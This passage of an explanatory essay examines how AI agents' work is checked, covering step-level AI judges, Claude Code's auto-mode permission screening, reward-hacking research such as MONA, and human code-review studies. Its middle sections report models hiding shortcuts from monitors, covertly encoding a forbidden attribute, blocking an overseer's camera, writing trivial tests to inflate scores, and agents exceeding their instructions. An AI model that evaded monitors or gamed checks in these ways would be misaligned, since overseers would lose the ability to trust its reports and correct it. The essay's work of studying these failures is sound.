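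The AI judges did worse. The best of the 20 that Fan and colleagues tested, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with extended reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps but correctly identified the *first* wrong step in only 65.8% of runs. The first error often looks reasonable, whereas later steps are easy to mark wrong once a run has gone off course. The lower figure matters more to anyone who wants to stop an agent before it does damage. Newer models would probably score higher on both measures. Training on 800 of the labelled runs raised one model's step accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%.

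Judges were generally too generous and had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often marked as correct. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the nature of the steps. Whether a search was useful may depend on whether the agent later uses what it found, so the step alone doesn't contain enough information to label it.

Good steps don't guarantee a good result, either. In the failed runs on one set of tool-use tasks, 64.3% of the steps were correct. On the document questions, 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were wrong. Scoring agents by their share of correct steps can also reward giving up. The weakest of the five agents had a surprisingly high share because it tended to quit difficult tasks early and so had less time to make mistakes.

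Judging the steps still adds information beyond judging the result. Fan and colleagues had judges pick one of eight attempts at each web research task by first keeping the attempts that seemed to have succeeded and then comparing their steps. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, this raised the success rate from 56.6% to 64.2%. A perfect choice among the eight would have reached 77.4%.

### Was the agent allowed to do that?

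A command rarely shows whether the user has permitted it, which is part of the goal. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, originally asked its user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated replacement for these requests. Obviously harmless actions run without screening, and a model screens the rest in two stages. A quick filter leans towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter has flagged. The model is given the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision.

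The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised the dangerous action but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The check accepted apparent consent without establishing what it covered. Judging even this small step properly requires some validation, because the check has to work out what the user wanted from a few casual words.

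### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

People's attention fades, which is a different weakness. Anthropic introduced auto mode partly because of approval fatigue, and in August 2026 it published an experiment measuring how much people miss.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because the command never ran.

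| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode performed equally well however long the session had lasted.

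Adding a human reviewer after the automated check would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because testers caught just six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode also caught but 5% of those it missed, so the ones it missed were apparently harder for people too. This overlap resembles the way AI judges miss some of the same errors.

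There is reason for caution about the exact numbers, partly because Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making it the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk, though they may have taken more care than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. The published results also omit how many safe commands each side blocked during the experiment. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, but excessive blocking is unlikely to explain the 89% because Anthropic's earlier test found a low rate of false alarms.

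The fall from 17% to 5% also has more than one possible cause. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the rates at different points come from different people. Those who had reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue also doesn't explain why fresh testers missed about five commands in six. Many had probably learned before the study that such requests are nearly always safe. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists approval fatigue beside automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and the experiment can't separate the two.

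All these explanations concern attention or trust, and they would hold even if the testers could understand the command. Anthropic describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous, and a model recognised nearly nine in ten of them. A professional shown one such command alone and warned that it might be harmful would presumably have stopped it far more often. Anthropic didn't run that comparison, but its usage data fit that expectation, since users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them.

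The chance *e* of misjudging an item therefore probably rises as the number *n* of items that the same person has to judge grows, and as bad items become rarer. The earlier job of 1,000 steps, with a fault in 1% of them, illustrates the effect if we assume that these catch rates apply to ordinary faults. The job would end up with no faults about a third of the time with a check that catches 89% of them, but only about once in 5,900 attempts with a person who catches 13.6%.

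Records of real use show a similar pattern. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky work.

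An automated check doesn't have the lapses in attention that a bored human reviewer might, but an opponent can study it. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic's check at first missed 12% of them. After Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting, the miss rate fell to 7%, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

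### When the check becomes a training target

Even without an attacker, a model can learn to get past a check if developers use the verdicts on its steps as rewards. Training then favours any behaviour that earns a good verdict, whether or not the step deserves it. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that models trained directly against step-scoring reward models can exploit quirks in the scoring without reasoning any better.

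Penalties have the same weakness. Suppose a shortcut earns an agent extra reward *G*, a monitor notices it with probability *q*, and the penalty is *F*. On average, the shortcut pays whenever

*G* > *q* · *F*

If *G* is 10, *F* is 50 and *q* is 0.3, the expected penalty is 15, which is more than *G*, so honesty is the better choice. But if the agent finds a way of working that lowers *q* to 0.1, the expected penalty falls to 5, and training will reinforce both the shortcut and the concealment. Baum (2026) uses this kind of analysis in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* to argue that more training can make an agent less safe, because it gets better at evading the monitor.

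In October 2026, Google reported a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Developers read this reasoning to find out what a model is doing, and the penalty made it a less reliable guide. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end.

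Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, which on its own would have suggested that the problem was shrinking, but features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. If those features track the real number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent.

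The run was small and separate from any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to larger runs. In a similar Google run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, the model's output mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but not that it caused the extra shortcuts, which might have become more common anyway.

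### Rewarding a forecast instead of a result

Hiding a shortcut is especially useful when the benefit comes later. An agent may take a step that looks innocent and earns nothing itself, but makes a later step score higher than it should. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this a multi-step reward hack. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is meant to remove the incentive for such hacks without needing to detect them.

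Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does, credits each step with everything that follows. At step *t* it favours the action with the highest expected value of

*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", favours the action with the highest value of

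*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ

where *A* is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

In one of the experiments, an AI model received a programming problem, wrote tests for it, and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether each one was valid and correct, but not on whether together they covered the problem. Suppose a thorough set and a trivial set of tests each earn 1 point, and the code then earns 0.6 points for passing 60% of the thorough tests or 1 point for passing all the trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the total, which is 1.6 points for the thorough set and 2 for the trivial one, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on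 the reward for the tests, which is 1 point in both cases, so it doesn't favour trivial tests.

With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, then poor code that passed them. Its measured score was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA produced a lower measured score but better code. The pattern held across ten repetitions of each method.

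In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model given ordinary training learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten application. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and with suspicion for an English one, then approved or rejected the loan to match. Its accuracy collapsed when the researchers swapped only the nationalities. The MONA model's accuracy did not change, and was about as high as possible without knowing the nationality.

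The researchers once reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so the model earned points for *mentioning* nationality. It still used the hidden code. The reward for the final decision was evidently enough to cause the concealment without pressure from the monitor, which makes this experiment a weaker parallel to Google's accident than it first appears.

In the last experiment, an agent in a simple grid monitored by a camera had to push one block into a hole. Ordinary training with a long enough horizon taught the agent to block the camera with one block and score twice, but MONA did not. The researchers then added random error to the overseer's forecasts. When the forecasts were poor, the agent had to plan further ahead by itself to finish the task, which brought it closer to the horizon at which it would block the camera. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a setting that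 worked.

These are small demonstrations. The two with language models had only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three to contain a tempting hack. They also told the programming model to play a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

The restriction that makes MONA safer also limits its performance. An agent that learns only plans an overseer can appreciate in advance won't learn brilliant plans that the overseer can't. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would rarely if ever produce such a move. In a game with perfect scoring, missing such moves would be purely a disadvantage. In a payments system, reviewers can't reliably tell whether a plan that baffles everyone is brilliant or exploits a gap in the score. The researchers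 didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they considered better monitoring sufficient.

The method also does not help with a hack that fits inside one step. The programming model could still write code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer, and an agent can still try to make a bad action look good to the overseer.

The forecast also has to stay independent of results. Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing it with a trial run, in which a fixed copy of the model completed the loan decision and the outcome determined the approval. The hidden code came back within a short period of training. This is a problem for agents that use tools, because their steps are hard to judge without knowing what happened next. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points out that researchers usually estimate an action's value from the eventual outcome. But step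 scores made that way have the same faults as the outcome score. An overseer who wants to avoid those faults must judge the step in advance, with less information than the AgentProcessBench labellers had when they disagreed on one step in ten.

The size of a step is partly a choice. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided an agent couldn't do unacceptable damage within it. A single refund is small enough to judge, but the overseer would have to judge thousands of them, and the testers' results suggest how accurate those judgements would be. Evaluating the whole refund button would take only one judgement, if a reviewer can make it accurately.

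## How well do reviewers judge a finished feature?

Software teams normally judge a finished feature in a code review. The author uploads the change with a short description, and a review tool shows the old and new code side by side. Automated tests run while one or more colleagues read the change and comment on specific lines. The author replies or revises, often several times, until the reviewers approve and the tool merges the change. This process is much lighter than the inspections Michael Fagan formalised in 1976, where a group went through the code line by line in long meetings.

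An approval combines three judgements, and a reviewer may be reliable on one and poor on another. A colleague who reviews the refund button has to decide whether it works, mostly by comparing it with the specification. They also have to decide whether it is good code for this project, since other engineers will read and change it for years. And someone has to decide whether the button is worth having, which nobody can learn from the code.

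### What reviewers comment on

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, compared what Microsoft's programmers wanted from review with what they got. They watched 17 employees review code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 comments from real reviews by topic. Finding defects was the most common main reason for reviewing, ranked first by 44% of the programmers. But only 14% of the comments were about defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as removing unused code or making a passage easier to read. Of the 78 comments about defects, most were about small logic errors, six were about high-level problems, and five were about security.

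Code that its author has already tested may contain few defects, so a low share of comments about defects doesn't prove that reviewers miss them. More worryingly, reviewers said the hardest part was understanding why the author had made the change, and some complained that colleagues commented on formatting because it was easy. In the survey, 91% said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which respondents mostly described as deeper. The chance of misjudging a feature therefore depends on the reviewer as well as the feature.

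Other researchers found a similar pattern when they counted the problems that reviews turned up. For *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (2009), Mäntylä and Lassenius observed nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and collected the results of 23 reviews by students. They counted as a defect anything the review team agreed was a shortfall in quality. Excluding false alarms, 77% of the company's defects and 85% of the students' had no effect on what the program did but made the code harder to understand or change, for example through a misleading name or a function in the wrong place. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, which classifies more than 1,400 changes that programmers made to their code during reviews, reports almost the same split, with about three maintenance problems for every functional one.

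These maintenance problems slow later work. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment on two systems that did the same job, in which adding a function took 28% longer in the one with the poorer structure. Tests that only run the code can't detect this kind of fault. So review probably helps more in judging whether a feature is good code for the project than in judging whether it works, even though programmers say they review mainly to find defects.

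### What reviewers miss

To measure how many problems reviewers overlook, researchers have to plant a fault and see which reviewers notice it, because a count of the problems found doesn't include the ones missed.

For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, mostly software developers, to review a change of about 140 lines in a system for managing staff holidays. Each version of the change contained an ordinary bug, which 76 people found, and one of two security flaws. In one, the code pasted a user's input straight into a database query, a well-known mistake that allows SQL injection attacks. In the other, the code never checked that the number of holiday days an employee bought was positive, so someone could "buy" minus ten days and receive money. After the first review, the researchers warned participants that the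 code contained a vulnerability and let them look again.

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues gave 150 developers a code change to review that had two flaws. It wrote sensitive data into an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. One group received no special instructions. The others were told to look for security problems, and some also had a checklist.

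| Planted flaw | Found in an ordinary review | Found when told to look for security problems |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%), including first-round finds |
| Negative number of days | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%), including first-round finds |
| Sensitive data in the log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 54 of 117 (46%) |
| Passwords protected with MD5 | 7 of 33 (21%) | 73 of 117 (62%) |

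In the second experiment, telling reviewers to focus on security raised the share found across the two flaws from 12% to 54%, about four and a half times. This is a very large effect for one sentence of instructions. The experiment's report describes these reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Checklists added no significant improvement, even when the researchers had tailored one to the flaws in the change.

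Reviewers can miss a fault because they aren't looking for that kind of fault or because they wouldn't recognise it. Instructions help with the first problem. One reviewer who missed the MD5 problem had assumed that "there would be some separate security assessment", which is reasonable but dangerous if every reviewer assumes it. But 45 of the 66 people whose code accepted a negative number missed that flaw even after the warning. Like SQL injection, the flaw comes from unchecked input, but it has no famous attack to remind reviewers of it.

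Volunteers in the experiments reviewed unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, and most people who opened the second experiment never finished it. Reviewers who know their own system would probably do better. Still, a person could read these changes in a few minutes, and the gift-card fault in the refund button is more like the negative-number fault than SQL injection, because reviewers have no textbook pattern to match it against.

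### Do larger changes get worse reviews?

A reviewer needs time to read, and concentration runs out. The blog Entropic Thoughts cites figures from the 2010 book *Making Software* that suggest a reviewer finds roughly one defect every ten minutes in the first hour of reviewing in a day, as long as they read less than about 50 lines per ten minutes. That is about 300 lines and six defects in the hour. A 3,000-line payments feature would take ten hours at that pace, or ten days for one reviewer, since the figures cover only the first hour of each day.

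In practice, teams don't slow down enough. Mäntylä and Lassenius observed a company where changes ranged from 100 to 5,000 lines, but seven of the nine review meetings lasted between 30 and 90 minutes. The reviewers had read the code beforehand, but each would have needed almost 17 hours to read 5,000 lines.

Splitting a large change into smaller ones may help reviewers less than expected. Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues ran a controlled experiment for *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), in which developers reviewed either one tangled change or the same work split into separate parts. Those with the split version reported fewer false problems, but they didn't find more of the real defects or understand the purpose of the change any better. The number of lines is also an imperfect measure of how much work a reviewer has to do. One of Bacchelli and Bird's respondents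 pointed out that a small change to unfamiliar code can require reading much more code than the change contains.

### Does reviewed code have fewer bugs later?

If review catches the faults that matter, the parts of a program that get more review should have fewer bugs after release. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues tested this on four releases of three large open-source projects in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (2014). For each component, they measured the share of changes that had been reviewed and how seriously reviewers had taken part. They then estimated the number of bugs fixed in the six months after release, allowing for factors such as the component's size and past bugs.

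Components with little review were estimated to have up to two extra bugs, and components with poor review participation up to five. Signs of poor participation included changes approved only by their author, changes nobody discussed, and changes approved faster than 200 lines an hour. But the share of changes reviewed made a significant difference in only two of the four releases.

Raw counts for Qt, a toolkit for building applications, show that the link between review coverage and later bugs varies between versions. In version 5.0.0, 222 of the 254 components with later bugs had been through review for every change, but so had 90% of all components. About 18% of the fully reviewed components had later bugs, compared with 23% of the rest, and McIntosh and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' bug counts. In the next version, the figures were 11% and 35%, and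 the difference was significant.

Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?*, reanalysed the Qt data and added Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review changed with small choices about which variables to include, and models that left review out fitted the data as well or better. Earlier bugs, component size and authorship patterns accounted for most of the variation that the models could explain. Krutauz and colleagues discussed this with McIntosh, who agreed that review measures probably don't explain more than the traditional ones.

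This is only weak evidence that review achieves nothing. Teams may review risky components most carefully, which would hide any benefit, and the kinds of faults reviewers mostly fix would never appear in a count of later bugs. But a principal can't conclude that a feature works just because someone approved it.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

All of these studies concern human authors. In March 2026, METR published a direct test of how experienced reviewers judge features and fixes written by AI. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported to open-source projects. An AI agent writes a fix and scores if it passes automated tests, which are based on the fix that the project eventually adopted.

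METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Two worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (which produces documentation), and one on pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models for 95 reported problems. Almost all had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know who had written each pull request. METR asked them to review as they normally would and decide whether they would merge each one.

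METR also mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Judged by the projects' earlier decisions, they were wrong about the other 32%. On average, they rated the human fixes as 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were apparently about final details. Standards may also have changed since the original merge, and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on. Only one maintainer reviewed each fix, so the study didn't measure how often two of them would have disagreed.

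To allow for this strictness, METR divided each AI model's acceptance rate by the human rate:

adjusted rate = share of AI fixes accepted ÷ 0.68

A model whose fixes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. METR counted any fix that failed the tests as a rejection. On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of problems, while maintainers would have merged its work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

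The adjustment relies on only 47 fixes, so the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. METR's margins of error leave out this uncertainty, which makes the adjustment look more precise than it is. The average gap would be roughly 16 points if the human rate were 54% and 29 points if it were 80%. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

#### Why they said no

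The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some fixes had poor code quality because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code, and some didn't solve the reported problem even though they passed the tests. The reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also judged more of its test-passing fixes to be functionally wrong. On many problems where earlier fixes had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's fixes failed only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved that quality. GPT-5 was noticeably weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

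LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) quotes Simon Ritter of the software company Azul, who argues that much of this comes down to a maintainer's personal opinion about style. He is surely partly right, since maintainers also rejected some human fixes. But METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a fix as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to acceptable, and the scores were still about half of those from the tests. This rating is also a matter of opinion, but a disliked variable name shouldn't be enough to make a fix fail it.

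The gap also ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. There was only one maintainer for pytest, so its larger gap could reflect either a more demanding project or a more demanding maintainer.

#### How far the result reaches

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because each had a single attempt, whereas a human author gets comments and tries again. Better instructions or one round of feedback would probably resolve many of the complaints about style. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human fixes. The changes were small (the human ones averaged about 17 lines), so the study covers only the simplest features.

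The models are also old. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. METR found weak signs that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference mostly vanished when METR looked only at the best model of each period. The gap between acceptance and test scores could now be smaller or larger.

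The warning about measurement should last longer. When METR converted the results into time horizons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both numbers are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks, but anyone who took the first as the length of task they could accept without review would have been badly misled.

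Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, and estimated that about 30% of them were broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked too little and let incomplete solutions through. Wrongly rejecting good work matters less in METR's sample, where maintainers found a valid fix that the tests had rejected for only one of 27 problems. Human reviewers may also be biased towards rejection. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci had people in an academic setting review machine-written code repairs, and found that wrong repairs were easier to identify than correct ones. This fits the fact that one fault is enough to show a repair is wrong, while confirming that it is correct means ruling out every fault.

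### Do AI reviewers help?

Software can do some of a reviewer's work. *What are code reviews really good for?*, a blog post, quotes a study of seven open-source projects in which 38% of the defects raised in reviews were of kinds that software could detect accurately. AI reviewers are meant to catch the rest, including faults that depend on what the code is for.

Independent evidence from 2025 suggests that AI-written reviews give human reviewers limited help. Rosalia Tufano and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 29 experienced reviewers, some of whom started from an AI-written review. Those reviewers agreed with most of the AI's points and tended to look only at the places it had flagged. They found more minor problems than reviewers working alone, but they did not find a larger number of serious ones or save time. The AI's review directed their attention, much as the security instructions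 did in the study by Braz and colleagues, but towards less important problems.

Umut Cihan and colleagues studied an AI reviewer on three projects at a company. Developers resolved 73.8% of its comments, which suggests that most were worth making. But the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. Other changes over the same period may have contributed, and reviews may have become more careful, though most of the developers noticed only a slight improvement in the code. Amro and Alalfi tested the review feature of GitHub's Copilot on code with known vulnerabilities and found that it often missed serious ones, including SQL injection, and commented on style and spelling instead. Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees said much the same about their human colleagues.

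The tools in these 2025 studies ran on models that are now well out of date. By 2026, AI systems told specifically to look for security holes, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, were finding many real ones. Nobody knows how many others they missed, but none of the 2025 tools found nearly as many. Better models must be a large part of the reason. The instruction may also matter, since "look for ways to break in" is a much narrower request than "review this".

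The OpenAI audit compared AI and human reviewers more recently, although it concerned tests and task instructions more than features. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers judged each task. The AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. Where the AI agents had named a kind of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs 74% of the time.

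The engineers and the AI route differed most about tests that checked too little. This was the engineers' most common complaint, affecting 9.4% of the whole benchmark (about 69 tasks), while the AI route found it in 4.1% (about 30). A missing test leaves no faulty line to point at, so a reviewer has to imagine what an incomplete solution would get wrong. Both groups examined only what the filter had flagged, so neither figure includes problems the filter missed.

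For the refund button, an AI reviewer would be most useful as an extra check, with instructions to look for particular kinds of faults. Tufano's result suggests that the human reviewer should read the code before seeing the AI's comments, because otherwise they may miss the same faults the AI missed. Even then, neither reviewer can be relied on to ask about gift cards unless told how customers pay.

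### Is the feature worth having?

METR's maintainers didn't have to judge whether a fix was worth making, because their projects had already decided that it was. For most new features, that decision is based on someone's belief that customers will like it. Companies with popular websites can test such beliefs by showing a feature to a random half of their visitors and comparing the two groups. Because the split is random, any difference too large to be luck must come from the feature.

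Ron Kohavi, who led Microsoft's work on these online experiments, reported with colleagues in 2009 that only about a third of the ideas they tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. About another third made no clear difference, and the rest made things worse. In products already refined for years, such as the search engine Bing, Kohavi and colleagues later put the success rate at 10% to 20%. A team had believed in each idea enough to build it, and the features had presumably passed code review.

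People are also poor at recognising good ideas. In 2012 a Bing employee proposed moving some of an advertisement's text into its headline. Managers gave the idea a low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer spent a few days building it. An experiment showed that it raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. A reviewer would have seen a trivial layout change and could not have judged its value from the code.

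An experiment replaces a cheap and unreliable judgement with an expensive and much better one. Suppose the furniture company wants to know whether letting customers press the refund button themselves makes people more willing to buy. At present, 5% of visitors buy something, and the company would care about a rise to 5.25%. A common rule for the number of visitors needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 16 · σ² / δ²

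where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ² measures how much individual visitors vary. For a yes-or-no outcome, σ² is *p*(1 − *p*), here 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. With δ = 0.0025, each group needs about 122,000 visitors. A shop with 10,000 visitors a day would have to run the test for more than three weeks, for a button whose code a colleague could read in an afternoon.

Even then, the verdict could be wrong. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size, and about 2.5% of features that do nothing will also pass the usual threshold for an improvement. If a company tests 1,000 features and 100 of them are useful, it will correctly identify 80. About 22 of the other 900 will also appear to succeed, so more than a fifth of the apparent successes will be worthless. If a third of the features are useful, the proportion falls to about 6%. As with the rare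 dangerous command, a positive verdict is less trustworthy when real cases are uncommon.

Judging a feature also requires choosing the right measure. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that made Bing return very poor results to the users in one experiment. People had to search again and clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were useless, so searches per person rose by 10% and revenue per person by 30%. By either measure, the bug looked like one of the best features Bing had ever tested. The team concluded that it should count how often people came back to Bing, which takes longer to measure but is closer to what a search engine is for.

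## If every part passes review, is the project sound?

Suppose the furniture company's payments system has forty features, and colleagues have reviewed and approved each one. Some approvals will be mistaken, and the number of mistakes grows with the number of features. But the system could fail even if all forty approvals were right, because two features can each meet their specifications and still not work together. For example, the refund button might send amounts in pounds while the bank module expects pence. One tester checks that the button sends "80" for an £80 refund, and another checks that the bank module pays out 80 pence when it receives "80". Both features work as specified, so both testers approve them, but a customer owed £80 receives 80p.

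Forty features make 780 pairs, and any pair could conflict like this. Some faults appear only when three or more features interact, so even checking every pair would miss them. Nobody reviews software that way, and large projects would rarely work if most pairs interacted in ways that mattered.

### Why most pairs don't matter

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon described "nearly decomposable" systems, whose parts interact weakly with one another but strongly within themselves. His example was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room even out in a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at one temperature. An observer can therefore predict a room's temperature over a few hours by looking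 only at that room, but over days also needs the average temperature of each other room, though not of its individual cubicles.

Software teams try to divide a system's features into groups that exchange information only through agreed interfaces. If forty features are divided into five groups of eight, 140 of the 780 pairs of features lie inside a group and 640 run between groups. A reviewer can then check the ten connections between groups instead of those 640 pairs. This saves a great deal of work, but only if the features keep to the interfaces.

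Simon's building also implies that weak interactions between parts take a long time to show. In a short test, each part may therefore seem to behave independently of the others, even if their interactions would have a large combined effect after several months.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, launched in December 1998, to a slow effect of this kind. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning flywheels. Sunlight pushing on its lopsided solar panel gradually added momentum to the wheels, and the spacecraft periodically fired small thrusters to remove it. Each firing also nudged the spacecraft slightly off course. Ground software calculated the size of each nudge, and navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the results to estimate the spacecraft's path.

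A written interface specification required that program to report in newton-seconds, but it reported in pound-seconds. One pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45, according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999).

The thruster figures would have been usable with the right unit attached, and the navigation software correctly treated them as newton-seconds. Strictly speaking, the fault lay in one component, whose output violated the interface specification. A reviewer could have found it by comparing the output with the specification, without knowing anything about Mars. But the navigators assumed that the data met the specification, and NASA found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end.

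There were signs of trouble for months. File errors kept the navigators from using the thruster data until April 1999, and within a week of starting they could tell that something was wrong with it. They had trouble identifying the problem because they tracked the spacecraft by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which reveals only motion towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly sideways. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, because engineers had dropped a plan to cancel the push of sunlight by flipping the spacecraft daily. Nobody had told the navigators about the change.

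The spacecraft's own software calculated the same nudges in the correct units and sent them to Earth. The navigators didn't know this until long after launch. Comparing the two sets of numbers early on might have exposed the error.

On 15 September the team adjusted the course so that the spacecraft would pass 226 km above Mars. Over the next week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The spacecraft needed an altitude of at least 80 km to survive. The team had discussed a further correction but had not prepared one. Later calculations with the right units put the spacecraft's closest approach at 57 km.

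The press release that announced the cause, reprinted in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, blamed NASA's systems engineering and checks rather than the original error. That seems fair, since large projects always contain errors. It is also mildly encouraging for verifying whole projects, because two checks could have caught the fault without anyone reading all the code. One was to follow a known thruster firing through to the course estimate, and the other was to compare the ground's numbers with the spacecraft's. Both would probably have taken much less work than another round of component reviews, but they needed someone whose job was to check the connections between components.

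### Drift

A project can also get worse through many small changes that each look fine. Large software systems have an architecture, a set of rules about which parts do what and how they communicate. Reviewers who see one change at a time may not notice that the system is drifting from those rules.

*Beyond the 'Diff'* (Casserini, Facchini and Ferrario, 2026) describes a web application in which all database requests must go through one dedicated layer of code. A user asks an AI agent to speed up the product catalogue by keeping a copy of the data in memory. The agent does this, but fills the copy by querying the database directly, bypassing the layer. The code passes the tests, the catalogue is faster, and the reviewer sees only a new import and a query.

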